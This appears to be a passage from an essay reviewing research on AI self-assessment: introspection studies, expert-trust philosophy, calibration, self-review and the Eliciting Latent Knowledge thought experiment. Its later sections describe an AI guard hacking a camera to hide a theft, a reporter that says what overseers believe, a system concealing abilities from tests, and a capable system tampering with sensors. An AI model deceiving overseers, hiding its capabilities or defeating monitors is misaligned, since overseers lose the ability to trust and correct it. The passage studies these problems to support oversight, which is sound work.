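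Song and colleagues also re-examined reports about temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan had found that a model could correctly identify its temperature after writing a sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026), Song's team showed that the reports followed the style of the sentence rather than the setting. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting, and when asked for a "factual" one, it generally reported a low temperature. A different model that read the same text could judge the temperature just as well, so these reports fail Lindsey's criterion of internality.

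### Reported decision weights

In 2025, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices for fictional characters with random preferences, then asked the models to state those preferences. They designed the test so that the models could not find the right answer in the prompt or work it out by common sense.

Atkinson and colleagues, who include Plunkett, repeated the experiment with newer models. Each character gives a weight between −100 and 100 to five attributes of a product. If *p*ᵢ is the weight of an attribute and *x*ᵢ is its value on a scale from 0 to 1, the character prefers the product with the higher

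*U* = *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + … + *p*₅*x*₅

Suppose a character gives noise a weight of −100 and capacity a weight of 60. A washing machine with a noise value of 0.2 and a capacity of 0.3 scores −20 + 18 = −2. One with values of 0.5 and 0.7 scores −50 + 42 = −8, so if the machines are otherwise equal, the character prefers the quieter one. The researchers train the model only on such choices and never show it the weights. They later ask for the weights in a separate conversation, so the model can't work them out by rereading its earlier choices.

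After 1,000 training steps, Qwen3-32B's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reported weights correlated at only 0.25 with the weights implied by its choices. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model had learned to describe its preferences without being trained to do so. Two smaller models chose well, but their reports tended to be the opposite of their actual preferences. The researchers cannot explain why.

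The reports could still be accurate for the wrong reason, so Atkinson and colleagues tested whether the same parts of the model produced both the choices and the reports. They trained 32 pairs of models. In each pair, one model reported a character's preferences accurately and the other reported the same character's preferences inaccurately. They then estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to the choices and to the reports. The similarity between the two sets of contributions, where 1 means identical proportions, averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones.

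This test might help when nobody can check a report, because it doesn't require understanding the report. But it is better at distinguishing groups than individual models. If the scores in each group followed a normal distribution, about half of the accurate reporters would score above 0.34, compared with fewer than one in 100 of the inaccurate ones. A high score would therefore be good evidence that a report is accurate, while a low score would be only weak evidence that it is inaccurate. The preferences were also very simple, and the researchers do not know whether the test works for more complicated reports.

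### Right answers that bypass the state

In another type of experiment, introduced by Li Ji-An and colleagues, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a pattern in a model's activations. They show the model some sentences with their group labels and ask it to label new ones. Correct answers may not show that the model knows about its activations, because the pattern may follow the meaning of the sentences, for example whether they describe something unethical, and the model can get that from the text.

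Singh and colleagues trained simple probes on the representations of the input words before the models' layers had processed them. These probes matched or beat the models' own answers. When the researchers built patterns from randomly shuffled labels, so that the patterns no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

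In a related experiment, other researchers asked models to rate, on three levels, how strongly they held a fact that the prompt contradicted, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Llama 3-70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3-27B 48%. Singh and colleagues' probes, which were given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", were right 50% and 57% of the time. The models' answers are therefore not evidence that they examined their beliefs.

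Training a model to report its internal states can teach it to infer them from the input instead. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), Tang, Kim and colleagues trained models to report quantities such as the activation of a single neuron, one small unit of the network. If a neuron is active mainly on French text, for example, a model could learn to report high activation whenever the text is French, without using the neuron's value. Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass. To detect it, they replaced the neuron's value while the model was running and checked whether the report changed.

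| Reports follow natural values | Reports follow replaced values | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Causal bypass |
| No | Yes | Detection of anomalies |
| Yes | Yes | Faithful report |

Ordinary training mostly produced causal bypass, especially for neurons in late layers. When the researchers included replaced values in the training, the reports followed them much more closely. The reports had already tracked natural values well, and this tracking improved only slightly on familiar types of text but more on unfamiliar ones. The ability to report values did not carry over to neurons or layers outside the training, although the researchers could add more of them with more data.

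Claims that models can control their internal states face a similar objection. Lindsey found that a model told to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence represented aquariums more strongly than one told not to. But the instruction names the topic, so success does not require private information. Aoki and colleagues removed such clues. Their models repeated one sentence for 50 turns and received a score based on their activations, but the researchers did not tell them how it was calculated. The models sometimes changed their activations in the rewarded direction, but the effects were small and inconsistent.

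### Training on questions with checkable answers

In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained models to answer questions about internal facts that researchers can check. Many current models contain hundreds of sub-networks, known as experts, and send each piece of text to only a few of them. A researcher might ask which expert layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". In one of the models, a guess would be right one time in 256.

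The models learned to answer many such questions, including some about which next word they had rated most likely. They could not learn to report what share of the work went to the leading expert. When two experts were almost tied, the models usually named one of the two but could only guess which had come first. Geiping calls this ability proprioception, after the human sense of body position, and distinguishes it from introspection because the internal state exists independently of the report and others can verify it.

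Ethan Perez and Robert Long have suggested that training models on checkable questions might also make their other reports about themselves more reliable. The evidence so far gives little reason to expect this to happen automatically. Tang's models did not generalise to neurons outside their training, and the gains in *Strangers to Themselves* were narrow.

The criticism does not undermine the claim that some models can detect artificial changes to their activations, because the researchers caused those changes and nothing in the text revealed them. It also does not undermine the claim that a model can learn to describe preferences it acquired only through making choices. But there is little evidence that models generally know their own states or behaviour better than outsiders do. Before relying on a model's explanation of a decision, a judge should therefore change the supposed reason and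 check whether both the decision and the explanation change.

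## Whether the system is the only one able to assess itself

Suppose an AI system predicts that a patient will develop kidney disease within five years, because of a pattern in her blood tests that no doctor can recognise. Her doctor might reason as follows:

1. The quality of the prediction depends on information the doctor lacks.
2. Only the system has that information.
3. Only someone who has the information can assess the prediction.
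4. So only the system can assess the prediction.

If this is right, the doctor must either accept the system's opinion of its own work or do without an assessment. The first premise is true here, as it was for people judging answers about stories they had not read. But the conclusion would not follow even if all three premises were true, because they imply only that nobody else can assess the prediction. The system might have all the information and still judge its own work badly.

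The third premise is false as it stands, because checking an answer can take much less information than finding it. Few people could quickly find the two prime factors of 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Likewise, the doctor could wait five years and see whether the patient falls ill, without learning the pattern. But waiting does not help her choose a treatment now, so she needs other evidence.

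### Five kinds of evidence for a novice

Philosophers have studied the same problem with human experts. John Hardwig argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that a layperson who lacks an expert's reasons for a claim can still have reasons to believe the expert has good ones. He imagined a novice choosing between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence the novice might use. The table applies them to the kidney prediction.

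| Kind of evidence | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | The system answers every objection from a rival system, which cannot answer the objections to its own view | A skilled debater can be wrong |
| Agreement from other experts | Other systems make the same prediction | They may all repeat one mistake |
| Appraisals by other experts | A medical regulator has approved the system | The regulator may not be competent |
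| Interests and biases | The company that sells the system ran the only trial | A whole field may share a bias |
| Track record | Of 200 earlier patients with a predicted risk of 70%, 140 fell ill | This patient may be unlike the earlier ones |

A novice who cannot follow an argument can still notice that one side rebuts every point and the other does not. Goldman thought this was some evidence of greater expertise, but warned that quick, smooth replies may only show that a speaker is well prepared. The reading experiments fit both of his points, since debate helped judges but models trained to win approval misled them.

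Goldman considered track records the most promising of the five. He argued that a novice who cannot judge an expert's current answer may still be able to judge some earlier ones, because a statement can be beyond a novice at one time and obvious at another. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether there is one. If someone is repeatedly right about such things in advance, a novice can conclude that the person knows something, without learning how they know it. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right drug out of tens of thousands. The novice can then give some trust to the people whom proven experts train or recommend.

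Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that people use these criteria but denies that novices can use them to decide whom to trust. For example, agreement among scientists is good evidence only if they did not simply defer to each other. Yet all scientists defer to colleagues to some extent, and only a specialist can tell how much deference is healthy in a given field. Levy concludes that the criteria only help people extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, so they don't help somebody who trusts the wrong sources. This is a strong objection to counting experts or scoring debates, but a weaker one to relying on a track record whose outcomes anyone can see. The doctor needs no special knowledge of the system to count how many of its earlier patients developed kidney disease.

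### Where only experts can recognise experts

Some fields may have no outcomes that a novice can see. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a field "obvious" if it produces results that an average adult can judge, and "subtle" if it does not. Car repair is obvious, because the car either starts or doesn't. Particle physics is subtle, but nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can tell that a reactor works, so outsiders have an indirect reason to trust the physicists. A subtle field with no such connection to an obvious one is a cognitive island, where people need expertise to recognise an expert. Nguyen considers morality and aesthetics the most likely examples.

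He also lists number theory as a plausible subtle field, and says that he could not tell a good proof from machine-made garbage. With Lean, a person who knows no number theory can now check a proof written in its formal language, although someone with mathematical training still has to confirm that the formal statement is the right one. So whether a field is an island can depend on which tools exist. A novice has no comparable tool for judging whether an AI system's moral advice is good, or whether a research question it proposes is worth a year's work.

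Nguyen argues that expert advice can be useful on a cognitive island, because experts also need advice and can recognise other experts. Some philosophers conclude that it is useless there, since the novices who need it cannot find it. But even experts must rely on their own judgment to choose advisers. People with moderately good moral judgment may find an adviser who improves it, while people with bad judgment will tend to choose one who makes it worse. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can happen without laziness or bad faith.

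The same thing could happen to a laboratory that chooses an AI judge for its research. If the staff are mistaken about what good research looks like, they will prefer a judge that makes the same mistake. They might then train the next model on that judge's verdicts and become still more confident. The earlier finding that AI judges accept wrong answers they would also have given suggests that the cycle could continue without human involvement.

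### Copies and rival models

The doctor's second premise is that only the system has the information. If "the system" means one running copy of a model, this is usually false, because the developer can start another copy and give it the same blood tests. A rival company's model may have learned the same pattern from similar data. It is harder to determine how much such a second opinion is worth.

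Goldman worked this out for human experts. Suppose that expert X believes a claim and expert Y agrees. The odds that the claim is true should rise by a factor of

[P(X believes it, if true) / P(X believes it, if false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if true) / P(Y agrees with X, if false)]

If Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second fraction is 1 and Y's opinion adds no evidence. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are as reliable as the guru, but the agreement of a thousand of them provides no more evidence than his opinion alone.

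Suppose the kidney system predicts disease for 90% of the patients who will develop it and 30% of those who won't. If the doctor thought the chances were even, a prediction of disease raises the odds to 3 to 1, a 75% chance. The table shows what happens when a second system makes the same prediction.

| Second system | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Probability of disease |
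|---|---|---|---|
| Near-perfect echo | 95% | 95% | 75% |
| Copy that catches some errors | 95% | 76% | 79% |
| Independent system of equal quality | 90% | 30% | 90% |

Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Goldman's calculation still holds whenever the two rates of agreement are equal. For AI systems, researchers can measure these rates on questions with known answers instead of assuming them.

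A model from another company is more likely than a copy of the system to catch an error, but the research on shared errors showed that the most accurate models tend to make the same mistakes. The other company's model may also lack information from the first system's work, such as the experiments an agent tried and abandoned, unless somebody gives it the logs.

### The diamond and the camera

Evaluators could also try to get the information directly from the system's activations. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, published in 2021 by the non-profit Alignment Research Center, is the best-known account of why this is hard. It describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The owners watch through a camera, and the system predicts what the camera will show if it takes various actions. Some actions might let a thief take the diamond and hack the camera so that it still shows the diamond.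 The system may have worked out that the diamond would be gone, but the owners would see nothing wrong.

The owners therefore train a "reporter", an addition to the system that reads its internal activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is safe. They train it on situations simple enough for people to know the answer. But two very different reporters could give all the right answers in training. One, a direct translator, reports what the system has worked out. The other, a human simulator, predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

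| Situation | Video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | Diamond | Safe | Safe |
| Diamond openly stolen | Empty stand | Gone | Gone |
| Diamond stolen, camera hacked | Diamond | Gone | Safe |

The owners can label the first two situations correctly, but the reporters disagree only in the third. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the general point that training on a list of answers without mistakes doesn't favour telling the truth over saying what the questioner thinks is true. If the list contained mistakes, training would favour the human simulator. For example, if thieves fooled the owners in 20 of 10,000 labelled cases, the simulator would score 100% and the direct translator only 99.8%.

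When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a person's. The system might represent the vault in terms that don't correspond to anything in human thought. *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains that the human simulator translates only the observations, such as the pixels of the video, and fills in the rest by reasoning as a person would. The simulator might therefore be the easier of the two to learn.

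ARC thinks it would be sensible to add many independent sensors, such as cameras that watch each other, but it would not rely on them. A sufficiently sophisticated system might defeat them all, and ARC wants methods that work even in the worst case. ARC also considers it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

ARC later offered prizes for better ideas. *ELK prize results* describes one that received an honourable mention, which was to reward reporters for being sensitive to what is really happening. If two worlds produce identical videos but only one contains the diamond, a human simulator must give the same answer for both, while a direct translator would give different answers. But a reporter could also earn this reward by changing its answers for reasons unrelated to the diamond. Without labels for the two worlds, the owners would not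 know whether it had done this.

The thought experiment assumes that the system has correct information about where the diamond is. A real system may be as deceived as its owners, in which case it has no correct information to extract. Researchers who inject a concept into a model know what it should report because they chose the concept, but nobody has a similar record of what a model has worked out for itself.

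### Drawing out answers without labels

If human labels lead to the human simulator, one response is to use no labels. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for a pattern in a model's activations that behaves as truth should. The researcher turns each question into two contradictory statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". The method then looks for a way to read probabilities *p* and *q* for these statements from the activations that makes the following as small as possible:

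(*p* + *q* − 1)² + min(*p*, *q*)²

The first part is the negation rule from the forecasting experiments. The second part penalises indecision, so 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.01. Swapping them to 0.1 and 0.9 gives the same score, so somebody still has to decide which end of the scale means "true".

A more serious problem is that other things besides truth obey these rules. Someone who believes the diamond is safe also believes that "the diamond is gone" is false. The deceived owners' beliefs are therefore as consistent as the facts, and the method could find either. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) cites an argument by Farquhar and colleagues that such methods often fail to find knowledge because activations contain many other prominent features. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) likewise says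 that one known failure of the method is finding prominent features unrelated to truth.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports better results with a different method, internal coherence maximization. It searches for a set of true/false labels that do not contradict each other and in which the model can predict each label from the others. According to the paper, models trained on these labels matched or exceeded models trained with human supervision on a variety of tasks, including acting as a general-purpose assistant. The method is useful where human labels are poor, but coherent labels can still be wrong. For example, a consistent flat-earther's claims also predict one another well, and a model that has read enough of them could label them all as true.

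Researchers can also train a probe on questions with known answers and hope that it works on others. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that such probes carried over reasonably well to new kinds of question with limited supervision. It identifies the main difficulty as finding patterns that remain reliable on questions people cannot verify. Like sandwiching, an experiment scored against an answer key cannot test for that reliability, because it uses only questions whose answers people can verify.

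*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model to produce outputs for judges of varying quality, with information about how good each judge is. People then ask the model for the output that an ideal judge would want, in the hope that it can extrapolate from mediocre and good judges to one better than any in its training. But training never includes the ideal judge, so the developers cannot check whether the model has extrapolated correctly or has only produced something that would impress the best judge it was trained on.

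### Confidence and accuracy

Even if a system has the information and reports honestly, its assessment is useful only when its confidence is calibrated. Answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 340 | 85% |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| 60% | 300 | 165 | 55% |

The average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers, is

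0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5 percentage points

The confidence is still informative, because the answers the system is surest about are right most often. A judge with these figures could treat "95%" as 85%. But a system that gave every answer a confidence of 71.5%, its overall accuracy, would be perfectly calibrated and still not help a judge decide which answers to reject. A judge therefore needs confidence that matches accuracy and is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

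The evidence on whether language models can assess their own answers is mixed. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* reports that Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that models can often estimate whether their answers are right, and that larger models do this better. But *Position* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises research in which models gave ranges with 99% confidence, and on average only 65% of the ranges contained the right answer.

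Those studies date from 2024, so their figures may underestimate 2026 models. The best AI forecasters now score about as well as superforecasters, which would be difficult if their probabilities were badly calibrated.

Measuring a system's calibration requires questions with known answers. A judge can trust the system's confidence on other questions only if the system is equally well calibrated on those too, which nobody can check directly. So even when a system assesses itself very well, the reason to rely on its assessment comes from outside the system.

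### Reviewing one's own work

Liu and colleagues cite studies in which models' reasoning often got worse when they tried to improve their answers by reviewing them without outside help. Where models did improve, the improvement vanished without external feedback.

A calculation shows how a reasonably good reviewer can do harm. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. On review, it corrects 30% of its wrong answers but also spoils 10% of its right ones. It gains 60 right answers and loses 80, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. If the system had started with 950 right answers, the same review would gain 15 and lose 95, and its accuracy would fall to 87%. Review helps only if

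(share of wrong answers corrected) / (share of right answers spoiled) > accuracy / (1 − accuracy)

A system that starts at 80% accuracy improves by reviewing its own answers only if it is more than four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. At 95%, it has to be more than 19 times as likely. Better systems therefore need much more careful review. External feedback, such as an error message from a program, helps because right answers rarely trigger it.

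Newer experiments are more encouraging. Criticism from a second copy of a model helped some of the judges Elasky and colleagues tested, and the main agents in the shadow evaluations caught the results their helpers had invented. A model can therefore find errors made by systems like itself, at least if it starts fresh or has records to compare with the claims. Neither experiment shows that it can find errors all its copies share.

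Models that grade answers also tend to prefer their own, which researchers call self-enhancement bias. This preference can be correct, since a strong model's answers may be better than the alternatives. Researchers can measure the bias with pairs of answers in which exactly one is correct. If a model prefers its own answer in 70% of the pairs but that answer is correct in only 55%, the model overrates itself by 15 percentage points. A model may favor answers because they are its own, but AI judges also accept errors they would have made themselves. Hiding the author's name would not remove this second kind of bias.

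### Developers as judges of their own models

The people who assess a system are often employees of the company that sells it. They know more about it than outsiders do, which makes their evaluations valuable, but the company gains from a good result. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) compare such self-evaluation to a firm auditing its own accounts or a drug company approving its own drugs. They acknowledge that some companies' self-evaluations are sophisticated and transparent but argue that a good method cannot make the evaluator independent. Several of them work for Forum AI, which builds independent evaluations, so they have an interest in this conclusion too.

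Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The difference doesn't prove that the companies distorted their results, because they may have funded mainly studies of drugs they expected to do well. But a reader who saw only the company-funded reports would get far too favourable a picture of the research as a whole.

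A result can also be more credible when it goes against the interests of the developer reporting it. When OpenAI reported faults in a benchmark it had recommended, it had little to gain by exaggerating. A result that favours the developer needs more support. Anthropic's own models made the ratings for its R&D Automation Index, so the developer's interest is combined with the possible bias of a model judging its own kind.

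Goldfarb and colleagues propose that outside experts write standards for judging answers and that AI judges apply them. They tested this on news reporting, where their judges agreed with the experts much more often than a leading model without the standards did. This suggests that people can give a machine some of the information it needs to judge answers. However, the test treated the experts' consensus as the right answer, so it could not reveal a mistake that the experts shared. Goldfarb and colleagues also keep their test questions secret so that developers cannot train on them, which means readers have to trust the new evaluator instead.

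### Differences that a system cannot perceive

Even an honest, calibrated system with no interest in the result may have errors it cannot discover. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, a single-author preprint from October, tries to prove this mathematically. He represents an agent by a partition of its possible inputs into groups. The agent can distinguish inputs in different groups, but not inputs in the same group.

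Take an AI judge that grades solutions by reading only the final digit of the answer. The reasoning in each solution may be valid or flawed, and the digit can be anything from 0 to 9, so there are 20 kinds of solution. The judge sorts them into ten groups. A valid and a flawed solution that both end in 7 look the same to it, so it must give both the same grade. It must also give the same reply if someone asks, after each one, whether it has missed anything. In symbols, if *P*(*s*) is what the agent perceives when it receives input *s*, and its reply *f* depends only on what it perceives, then

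if *P*(*s*₁) = *P*(*s*₂), then *f*(*P*(*s*₁)) = *f*(*P*(*s*₂))

Reports of this kind therefore cannot show that the two inputs differ. Mahran concludes that an agent cannot determine the upper limit of its own perception, though it may learn about a blind spot from another agent that sees the difference.

The proof is short because the assumptions do most of the work:

- The agent always gives the same reply to the same input. Any randomness counts as part of the input.
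- It remembers nothing from one input to the next.
- It can either tell two inputs apart or not, with nothing in between.
- It receives the two inputs separately. Showing them side by side counts as a third input, and the agent may then notice the difference.

One practical way around the result is to drop the last assumption, since a judge that misses a flaw in one solution may notice it when comparing two. The result also allows an agent to say correctly that it may have missed something, as long as it says so in both cases.

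The result is also much more limited for language models, because Mahran counts any route from input to reply as perception, including copying. A model that can repeat a proof word for word can therefore tell it apart from every other proof, so it has no blind spots of this kind among texts it can copy. If it then approves a false proof, this counts in Mahran's theory as a lack of competence, which the theorem does not explain. Most errors in AI-written mathematics and research are probably of this type.

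The theorem applies better to facts that never reach the system. A guard that sees only the video, however intelligent it is, cannot tell whether the diamond is safe or has been stolen while a hacked camera still shows it in place. It may warn the owners that cameras can be hacked, but it will give the same warning in either case. According to Mahran, adding another monitor helps only if it can distinguish situations that the existing ones cannot. Another copy of the guard watching the same video would add nothing, but a scale under the diamond would help.

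Mahran also considers systems that choose their reports strategically. If a system falsely reports that it can detect a difference between two inputs, a judge who can see the difference can expose the false report by testing the system on both. But a system that hides its ability to detect the difference can behave exactly like one that lacks it, so no test of its behaviour can prove that it has the ability. Tests can therefore show that a system is able to do something, but they can't show that it is unable to unless the system cooperates.

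The diamond's owners can also compare a source of evidence that the system controls with others that it doesn't. Mahran proves that the system can then hide only what all the other sources miss. This supports using many different sensors, but the proof assumes that the system doesn't tamper with the other sources, and in ARC's worst case it is capable enough to do so.
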